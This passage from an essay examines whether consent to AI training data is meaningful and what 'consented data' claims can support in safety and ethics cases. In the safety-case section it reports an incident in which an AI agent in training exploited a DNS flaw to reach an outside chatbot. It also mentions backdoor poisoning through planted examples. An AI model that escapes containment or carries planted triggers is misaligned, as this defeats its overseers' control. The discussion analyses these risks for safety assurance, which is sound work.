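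The scope problem is still a good reason to distrust open-ended requests. Mara can judge a request to train a tool that suggests colours inside one drawing app much better than a request to train "AI models". A developer can keep to that narrow purpose if it runs the tool itself, but not if it publishes the weights, because it can't control what other people do with them. Stating a narrow purpose also rules out inferences like Target's, since suggesting colours doesn't require learning anything about Mara.

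In *Yes, But Not Always. Generative AI Needs Nuanced Opt-in*, Hutiri, Scheuerman and colleagues (2026) suggest asking for permission again when somebody uses the model. In their design, artists record their conditions in a registry, and software checks each request against them. In one example, the system refuses a user's request for the song "Rolling in the Deep" in the voice of the musician Grimes, who allows the use of this voice only with the user's own songs. Artists can change or revoke their permission, or grant it for a limited time. Users cannot refer to anyone who isn't in the registry.

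Hutiri and colleagues work at Sony AI, whose parent company owns a major record business, so they have an interest in this kind of control. They acknowledge that nobody has established how accurately such a system could check requests, and that it cannot get consent for a whole genre. A user who asks for "soft watercolour animals" could therefore get something close to Mara's work without naming her. The registry could limit what people do with her name and style, but it can't replace her consent to training.

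The temporality problem concerns withdrawing consent. Pistilli and Trevelin assume that consent is meaningful only if people can withdraw it, and argue that AI training prevents this because data leave traces in the model, developers keep modifying the model, and other developers may train new models on its outputs. They call the weakening link between the original permission and later uses "consent decay".

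People can validly consent to things they can't undo, such as donating a kidney or giving a newspaper interview. The GDPR also doesn't require an organisation to undo what it did before someone withdrew consent. But people should know before they agree that they can't reverse the decision, and developers can make it less permanent.

One way is a time-limited licence. Mara might let a company train on her drawings for two years, on condition that it stops offering the resulting model by an agreed date and doesn't train successors on that model's output. She would need the last condition because, as Hutiri and colleagues point out, a developer can use synthetic data from one model to train the next without the originals. A licence that only stopped the developer from copying her files after two years would give her little protection.

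Asking people to renew their consent can also help make it meaningful. Under the EDPB's guidelines, consent has no fixed lifetime but stops being valid if the processing changes considerably, and the EDPB recommends asking again at suitable intervals. A new generation of models is a natural time to ask, because the developer is preparing a new training set anyway. People who have changed their minds can then drop out easily.

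Pistilli and Trevelin object that companies often can't do this because they lack the original datasets or no longer know whose data is in them. This is a strong objection to buying data without records of who contributed them, but it doesn't apply to Mara's site, which has her email address. Asking too often would cause click fatigue again, so once per generation is probably enough.

The autonomy trap is the most ambitious of the three arguments. Consent matters because it expresses people's autonomy, yet people who consent to training help build systems that may later restrict them. A lender might refuse people credit based on financial data they agreed to share. A voice model might make them appear to endorse views they reject. By consenting, people would then undermine the autonomy that gives consent its value.

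But many autonomous choices, such as taking out a mortgage or having a child, also close off later options. Pistilli and Trevelin could reply that people understand mortgages better than AI training, but that returns us to the scope problem. They also discuss the philosopher Catherine Flick's view of informed consent as waiving particular expectations rather than exercising autonomy. On this view, Mara gives up her expectation that nobody will train on her drawings but keeps her expectation that nobody will pass off other work as hers, so agreeing to the training does not undermine her control over what is presented as her work.

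The autonomy trap contains a better argument, about people's combined choices. Mara's 600 drawings make almost no difference to an image generator, but the work of 100,000 illustrators may produce one that lowers all their fees. Mara would then earn less whether or not she consented, so even a perfect consent form would give her little protection.

This is a reason for illustrators to decide together, for instance by having a union negotiate payment and limits on competing uses. Mara should still decide for herself whether to accept the terms, as with performers' replicas.

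These replies suggest that consent to training can be meaningful, though it covers less than developers may want. Pistilli and Trevelin also accept some forms of consent. They praise Apple's health tools, which let people choose what data to share, with whom and for what purpose.

### What strict conditions would cost

Developers might object that strict conditions for consent would deprive them of the data they need for useful models. *Can Performant LLMs Be Ethical?* (2025) tested a related claim by training language models with 1.5 billion weights, small by current standards, on web data with and without the sites that had opted out of crawling. As of January 2025, leaving those sites out made almost no difference to the models' general knowledge, but the models did worse in specialised fields such as biomedicine without data from the major publishers.

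The result is encouraging for developers that respect refusals. It is much less informative about asking everyone first, because the researchers could still use every site that had not refused, and an opt-in rule would exclude most of those sites. In biomedicine, a few large publishers control much of the missing text, so a developer can negotiate with them, though it would still have to consider whether they can consent on their authors' behalf.

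The conditions also leave a developer free to defend its training on other grounds. They determine only when it may claim to have consent.

Another worry is that strict conditions hide how willing people are, because many who would agree never get round to answering. *Who sets the consent signal?* (Lawenda, 2026) provides good evidence that inertia matters. In October 2026, Lawenda checked 3.4 million websites in Poland, the Czech Republic, Slovakia, Hungary and Germany for machine-readable refusals of AI training. The refusals appeared on 60 to 95 percent of a platform's sites when the platform set them by default, but on at most 2.1 percent when owners had to switch them on.

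Shoptet, a platform for online shops, produced 78 percent of the Czech refusals through its default setting. Without those refusals, the share of Czech sites refusing would fall from 3.82 percent to 0.84 percent. Lawenda calls such signals "delegated consent", because the platform sets them on its users' behalf. Shoptet's figures therefore don't show that most Czech shopkeepers object to AI training. If Mara had been on a site that refused for her, she would likewise have had no more say than she had in April.

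Inertia can also hide unwillingness, since many of the 98 percent of owners who don't switch on a setting to refuse may not know it exists. Ajmani and colleagues interviewed an unusually engaged group, who thought that many people whose data train AI would refuse if they knew. A developer that estimates refusals from crawled data will also miss some of the clearest ones. Lawenda compared a list of Slovak sites from Common Crawl with a random sample of all registered Slovak domains. The list missed about a third of the refusals, because sites that block Common Crawl's crawler rarely appear in its data.

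Both errors come from treating silence as an answer, so the remedy is to ask people directly. Cloudflare, which runs network services for websites, already asks the owners of new domains whether they want to block AI crawlers. Mara's site could have done the same when she uploaded her sketches.

A developer can't reach everyone this way, but it can survey a random sample of the rest. If 80 percent of the illustrators in the sample were willing, that might help to justify training on grounds other than consent, but the developer still wouldn't know whether Mara was willing.

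## What a "consented data" claim can support in a safety case or an ethics case

A developer that describes its data as "consented" is usually trying to convince someone, such as a regulator, a business customer or its own board. Engineers write safety cases to convince people that a dangerous machine is safe, and AI developers have begun to adopt the method. A safety case is useful for judging claims about consent because its author has to explain how each piece of evidence supports the conclusion.

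### How a safety case works

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe "for a given application in a given operating environment", according to the standard definition quoted in *Clear, Compelling Arguments* (Feakins, Habli and Morgan, 2026). The British nuclear industry formally introduced the method in 1965, and makers of aircraft and cars now use it too.

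Suppose an AI company claims that a model still in training cannot reach computers outside the company. It argues that the model could do so only through the network, and that the network has no route to the internet. Its evidence is the network's settings and tests in which other models try to break out. A defeater is a fact that, if true, removes the support a piece of evidence gives to a claim. 日本時事新聞's *OpenAI、開発中AIの安全策を3段階で公表 訓練はネット遮断、停止は35秒以内* (2026), a Japanese news report, describes one that OpenAI encountered on 20 September 2026. An AI agent working on a training task exploited a flaw in how the company had set up DNS, the system that matches internet names with addresses, and sent questions to an outside chatbot. Monitoring software detected this within 15 minutes. OpenAI paused training and evaluation of its most capable models until 1 October and added blocks in two independent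 layers.

The reasoning that connects evidence to a claim matters as much as the evidence. Feakins and colleagues criticise a published template in which evidence directly supports the claim that a system "poses no risk of novel Cyberattack", with no reasoning in between. A company that concludes "we wronged nobody" directly from "users clicked accept" makes the same mistake.

Anthropic and Google DeepMind refer to safety cases in their safety frameworks, and the UK's AI Security Institute made them a research priority in 2024. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argued that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, in which a model learns from graded attempts. It called full safety cases an "aspirational north star" because they are harder to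 make rigorous for AI than for aviation or nuclear power.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, from 18 November 2026, divides a model's life into research, internal use, and public release. The company reviews both the model and its safeguards before the model moves to the next stage. It relies on alignment (training the model to behave as its developers intend), containment, safeguards that block dangerous requests and actions, and monitoring. None of these protections depends on whether people consented to the use of their data for training.

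### The same format for ethics

Porter, Habli and colleagues (2022) adapt the safety case to ethics in *A Principles-based Ethics Assurance Argument Pattern for AI and Autonomous Systems*. The top claim in their template is that using a system for its intended purpose will be ethically acceptable, which they define to mean that the people it affects "could not reasonably reject" the decision to deploy it. Arguments about benefit, harm and human autonomy support a further argument that the system distributes these fairly, and openness about the system and its development supports all of these arguments. The evidence gives "defeasible reasons" to believe the top claim, meaning that new facts could overturn them.

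Consent comes under the principle of autonomy. In the paper's example of a driverless taxi service, passengers, pedestrians and residents should have the information and the chance to agree or opt out. Where asking them isn't feasible, trustworthy regulators may consent on their behalf. Calling this "consent" stretches the word, because a pedestrian who never gave a regulator authority to waive their claims still has those claims. The regulator's approval is better understood as a justification for going ahead without consent, like a review board's waiver in medical research.

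The template concerns agreement to the use of a finished system, but some of the people whose videos helped train the taxi may live thousands of miles from the nearest one. An ethics case that covers them needs an additional claim that the developer did not wrong them by using their data. Porter and colleagues hold that the use of a system cannot be ethical if its design and development were not, which is a reason to include this claim. Taken literally, their principle means that wronging one contributor among millions would make every later use of a model unethical. It is more reasonable to ask whether the developer has remedied the wrong, for example by paying compensation and leaving the data out of the next model.

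Even perfect consent from every contributor would not establish the top claim, because Porter and colleagues also require that no group bears only risk, and that people who take on risk for minimal benefit receive something in return. If illustrators freely agreed to training and then lost commissions to the resulting model, the ethics case would still have to address their lost income.

### What developers and certifiers claim

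In 2026 developers published a good deal about their training data, but they claimed less about consent than their critics might expect. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, dated 1 September, is more than 200 pages long and devotes about half a page to training data. The sources it lists are openly accessible web pages, datasets of both public and private origin, and text that other models wrote. Anthropic's crawler follows robots.txt and does not enter password-protected pages. The company says that it conducts "due diligence on the training data we use", but it does not claim that anybody consented.

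Anthropic is right not to claim that people consented to the use of writing it crawls from the web. A robots.txt file that allows crawling shows only that a site's owner has not refused, and the owner may not have written anything on the site. Anthropic also sets standards of pay and workplace safety for the crowd workers who rate its models' answers. These workers know they are producing data for an AI company, so their consent would be easier to show, but Anthropic does not claim it either.

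The EU's AI Act requires companies that provide general-purpose models to publish a summary of their training content, using a template from the European Commission. Anthropic's *Public Summary of Training Content* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 lists public datasets such as Common Crawl, commercially licensed data, other private datasets, crawled pages, user data, synthetic data and physical texts. Anthropic may use a person's chats if they send feedback or if the person "otherwise chooses to allow us to use their data". That phrase covers both a user who deliberately allowed training and one who pressed "Accept" while the switch allowing it was already on.

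The template has no field for how a company asked its users, or for what they would have lost by refusing. A developer can answer yes to the question on licences if it has agreements with rights holders "or with their representatives", even if no writer or photographer knew about the deal. Anthropic also reports that it may use data from its employees' work with internal models. European regulators would doubt that those employees had consented freely, but Anthropic doesn't present the data as consented.

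California's AB 2013 has a similar purpose. According to AGORA's *California AB 2013 (AI Training Data)*, the law was enacted in September 2024 and gave developers until 1 January 2026 to publish information about the data used to train their generative systems. plainstamp's compliance guide, *California AB 2013*, identifies 12 categories of required information, including who owns the datasets and whether they contain personal information. Developers must also state whether they bought or licensed the data, but not whether the people in it agreed to its use. Crowell & Moring's *California’s AB 2013 Requires Generative AI Data Disclosure by January 1, 2026* (2025) notes that the law requires only "high-level" information, does not define that term, and provides no compliance mechanism.

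The law firm Goodwin (2026) reports that OpenAI and Anthropic each posted a disclosure when California's Assembly Bill 2013 took effect, and other developers are likely to copy their approach. According to *California Assembly Bill 2013 (2024)* on Kris Yotam's wiki, Anthropic described personal information as a by-product of collecting public web pages, and both companies acknowledged that their data may include copyrighted work. On 29 December 2025, just before the law took effect, xAI sued to block it.

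Fairly Trained, an organisation that certifies AI companies, objects that creators "don't get a say" when companies train on their work without a licence. Its *Licensed Model Certification* requires all of a model's training data to be in the public domain, owned by the developer, under a suitable open licence, or provided for training under a contract. A licence from a record label or stock image library "is considered consent for these purposes", so a certified model may still be trained on work whose creators had no say. Fairly Trained acknowledges that people disagree about whether individual creators must consent and whether an opt-out is enough, and it does not propose its certificate "as an end to the debate". Its stated aim is to distinguish companies that license data from those that scrape it and claim fair use.

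The certificate usefully requires any model that generates synthetic training data to meet the same standard, so a developer can't train a certified model on the output of one that scraped the web. Applicants must also show that they keep records and check whether their suppliers hold the necessary rights. But Fairly Trained judges them on a written submission, and its published criteria don't mention how a supplier got its own permission. The agency that withheld Mara's fees until she signed could apparently supply data for a certified model.

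The table compares these statements with the premises of the argument from consent. It leaves out P1, that using the data without consent would wrong the person, because P1 is a moral premise that no record of agreement can establish.

| Statement | P2: the person consented | P3: the consent is valid | P4: it covers this use | P5: nobody else has a claim |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Crawler follows robots.txt | No, only that the site owner did not refuse | No | No | No |
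| Users chose to allow training | For account holders, if they made an active choice | No | Yes | No |
| Developer has commercial licences | For whoever signed | No | If the licence mentions training | No |
| Fairly Trained certificate | For the rights holder | No | Yes for contracts, less clearly for open licences | Partly, through checks on the supplier's rights |
| AB 2013 disclosure | No | No | No | No, though it can reveal that personal information is present |

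None of these documents supports P3, the premise most vulnerable to pressure. Even together, they don't show whether anyone agreed under threat.

### Why consent says little about dangerous behaviour

If two developers start from the same random weights and train identical models on the same files in the same order, the training software makes the same adjustments and the finished models have the same weights. This is true even if every contributor to the first model consented and the second developer took the files without asking. If one model will help a user build a weapon, so will the other. Only the second developer has wronged people, but no test of the models could show which developer that was.

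A reviewer can use a likelihood ratio to measure how much a consent claim should change the odds that a model is dangerous. The ratio is the probability of the new evidence if the model is dangerous, divided by its probability if the model is safe, and the reviewer should multiply the odds by it. If the reviewer already knows exactly what is in the dataset, the news that everyone consented has a ratio of one, so the odds don't change.

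A claim that the data was consented might carry some weight if the reviewer doesn't know what is in the data, because developers that ask permission may be more careful in general. Suppose that half of safe models have consented data, but only 40 percent of dangerous ones do. Consented data is then 0.8 times as likely in a dangerous model as in a safe one, and a reviewer who began with a 5 percent chance of danger should lower it to about 4 percent. Suppose instead that the model passes a behavioural test that catches 90 percent of dangerous models and wrongly fails 10 percent of safe ones. The chance of danger then falls from 5 percent to about 0.6 percent. These numbers are invented, and the assumption that consent goes with carefulness is generous, because a company's legal department may look after its consent records while a different team neglects its security.

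In practice, developers rely on evidence about how models behave. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* bases risk assessments on evaluations, expert judgement, monitoring and past incidents. In its September system card, Anthropic raised its estimate of the risk of catastrophic harm from misaligned models from "very low" to "low" because of incidents involving models in cybersecurity evaluations. Signed consent forms would not have justified leaving that estimate unchanged.

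Provenance records, which show where each item came from, when it arrived and who supplied it, are the best candidate for an exception. A developer that keeps them to prove consent can also use them for safety. If it discovers that one supplier planted examples that make a model misbehave when given a secret cue, it can find everything else from that supplier and remove it before the next training run. Porter and colleagues treat the origin and quality of data as a safety matter. Feakins and colleagues give another reason to take such records seriously, arguing that a safety case should cover a system's whole life, from the start of development, whereas AI researchers have concentrated on tests of finished models.

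A company can keep records of where its data came from without anyone's consent. For example, a scraper can log the address and date of every page it copies. Consent also doesn't keep out bad data, because someone who wants to plant harmful examples will readily agree to training. A safety case should therefore cite the records, rather than consent, as evidence that the developer can trace and remove bad data. The developer should test that claim separately, for instance by planting harmless marked items in the data and checking whether staff can find them all.

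Consent can also affect safety by changing what goes into the dataset. In the experiment on sites that opted out of crawling, small models became worse at biomedicine without the major publishers' texts. Such a model might give worse medical advice, so respecting refusals could make a product slightly less safe. That is a reason to test its medical answers and perhaps negotiate for better sources, but not to ignore the refusals.

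If a safety case claims that a chatbot will not reveal users' medical details, users' consent to training doesn't make a leak less likely. Consent could affect whether a leak counts as harm, but only if users also agreed to disclosure, and hardly anyone who allows training on their chats expects a stranger to read about their diagnosis.

### Answering the defeaters

In an ethics case, a developer can use consent to support the claim that it did not wrong the people who agreed. It has to back P2 to P5 with evidence and then look for facts that would undo that evidence. Four are especially common in AI training:

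- The user never touched a default. A log entry reading "training: on" then doesn't show that the person consented (P2). The developer can answer with a record of an active choice and a copy of the screen that the person saw. If only a preset switch is on record, it can ask again with neither answer preselected.
- The permission was part of a bundle. This may undermine its validity (P3) or its scope (P4). The developer can show that people were able to refuse training alone, or else produce the wording they accepted, any earlier promises about the service, and proof that those who refused could take their files with them.
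- Someone else signed. The contributor may not have consented at all (P2), or may have signed under a threat from the intermediary (P3). A contract giving the intermediary authority over AI training answers only the doubt about authority. To deal with threats, the developer needs to have contacted contributors directly and let them refuse without the intermediary knowing.
- Withdrawal is impossible or nearly so. This defeats consent if the developer hid the fact. The evidence is what the notice told people about trained models before they agreed, together with records showing that a deletion request really does keep an item out of later training sets.

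Anthropic's promise about deleted conversations covers only "future model training". A user who doesn't know how training works may not realise that this excludes models already trained, so a notice with a plain sentence about existing models would be better evidence.

The developer also has to consider people who never appear in its consent records, such as a friend whose diagnosis a user typed in, because they may still have a claim (P5). The developer could show that it filters out such details and measure how often the filter misses them.

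### One million accounts

Suppose a company that runs a writing assistant trains a model on text from one million accounts and announces that all of it is "consented data". Its records show five routes:

- 150,000 people answered "yes" to a separate question about training, with no answer preselected and nothing to lose by refusing.
- 400,000 pressed "Accept" on a notice that contained a preset training switch.
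- 250,000 agreed to training as a plainly stated condition of using the service.
- 120,000 have accounts that their employers opened, and an administrator at each employer agreed to training for all of them.
- 80,000 did not reply to an email announcing that training would start unless they objected.

The company surveys a random 1,000 of the 400,000 people who pressed "Accept", and 450 say they knew the notice allowed training. This suggests that about 180,000 of the 400,000 gave valid consent. The margin of error is about three percentage points, so the true number is probably between 168,000 and 192,000 if people answer honestly. People may be reluctant to admit that they did not read a notice, in which case the estimate is too high.

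Of the 250,000 who accepted training as a condition, 50,000 were existing customers whose documents the company had promised to store and then threatened to delete if they refused. Consent is invalid for those who agreed because of the threat. Some would have agreed anyway, but the company has no record of which ones, so the count below excludes all 50,000.

| Route | Accounts | Someone agreed | The account holder agreed | The account holder's consent was valid | Consent meets the GDPR's conditions |
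|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate question | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 | 150,000 |
| Preset switch | 400,000 | 400,000 | 400,000 | 180,000 | 0 |
| Condition of service | 250,000 | 250,000 | 250,000 | 200,000 | 0 |
| Employer's administrator | 120,000 | 120,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| No reply | 80,000 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 920,000 | 800,000 | 530,000 | 150,000 |

The "consented" share is therefore 100 percent if silence counts as consent, 92 percent if any signature does, 80 percent if account holders must have acted themselves, 53 percent if their consent must be morally valid, and 15 percent if it must meet the GDPR's conditions. An American court might enforce the terms against nearly all of these people. The last column assumes that the company keeps proper records and lets people withdraw easily. It also treats consent to training as an unnecessary condition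 of service for a writing assistant, as a European regulator probably would.

Counting accounts can mislead. If the employers' accounts produced 40 percent of the text and the other accounts each produced the same amount, the account holders who agreed themselves hold 80 percent of the accounts but wrote only about 55 percent of the text. The company might also find that 12 percent of accounts contain confidential facts about somebody else. If these are spread evenly, they include 63,600 of the 530,000 accounts with valid consent. The company could use the text from the remaining 466,400 without wronging the account holder or, so far as it knows, anyone else.

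The preset switch creates a further problem, because the company can estimate from the survey how many people gave valid consent but can't identify them. Training on all 400,000 accounts would use the writing of about 220,000 people who did not knowingly agree, while leaving out every account would exclude about 180,000 that the company had permission to use. Asking everyone again would separate the two groups, except for people who don't answer.

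Only the 15 percent who answered a separate question have records showing that they were willing to contribute. The other 85 percent were not necessarily unwilling. Many of the 250,000 may not have minded, and the company could find out by asking them without the condition.

### A little weight, or none?

Reviewers still have to decide how much weight to give doubtful agreements. One view is that they should count for a little. Engineers and judges regularly combine pieces of weak evidence, and someone who would have agreed to training is more likely to click on a preset switch than someone who feels strongly against it. Dougherty's scalar approach, on which consent can be partly valid, adds a moral reason. And if imperfect requests count for nothing, a company may rely on fair use and never ask. Fairly Trained defends its certificate partly on this ground, arguing that companies that license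 data deserve applause and that rights holders who are asked can bargain for pay and credit.

The opposite view is that evidence with an unanswered defeater supports nothing. A preset switch produces the same log entry for an enthusiastic user and for one who never saw it. Having many entries doesn't help, because they all came from one screen and share its flaw.

Weak claims can also do harm by displacing better evidence. Feakins and colleagues describe "paper safety", in which a safety case becomes a bureaucratic exercise that confirms what a company has already decided. They connect this with the view of the AI safety researcher Ryan Greenblatt that safety cases have bad "epistemic effects" and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. A figure of 92 percent is easy to produce from a database and looks reassuring in a report. A reviewer who sees it may not ask for the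 survey, the copy of the screen or the letters to employees, and the developer then has little reason to collect them. The danger is greater in a safety case, because work on consent records takes time away from testing what the model does.

A reviewer would do better to use doubtful consent to support a weaker claim than to ignore it. Ignoring it could guard against displacement, but would throw away some information. In the example, neither the 220,000 people who did not notice the switch nor the 50,000 who faced a threat to their documents should count towards the claim that the company wronged nobody. But the company did tell the 220,000 about training and give them a way to refuse, which may modestly support a separate claim that it treated them better than if it had taken their text in secret. The ethics case would list the 220,000 among the people with a possible complaint and explain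 what the company would do for them, such as asking again and leaving their writing out until they reply.

The same rule would give consent no weight in a safety case's claims about dangerous behaviour, because consent doesn't support even a weaker claim about behaviour. The company would still have an incentive to ask, because it would get full credit for the 150,000 people who answered a fair question and could raise that number by asking more people.
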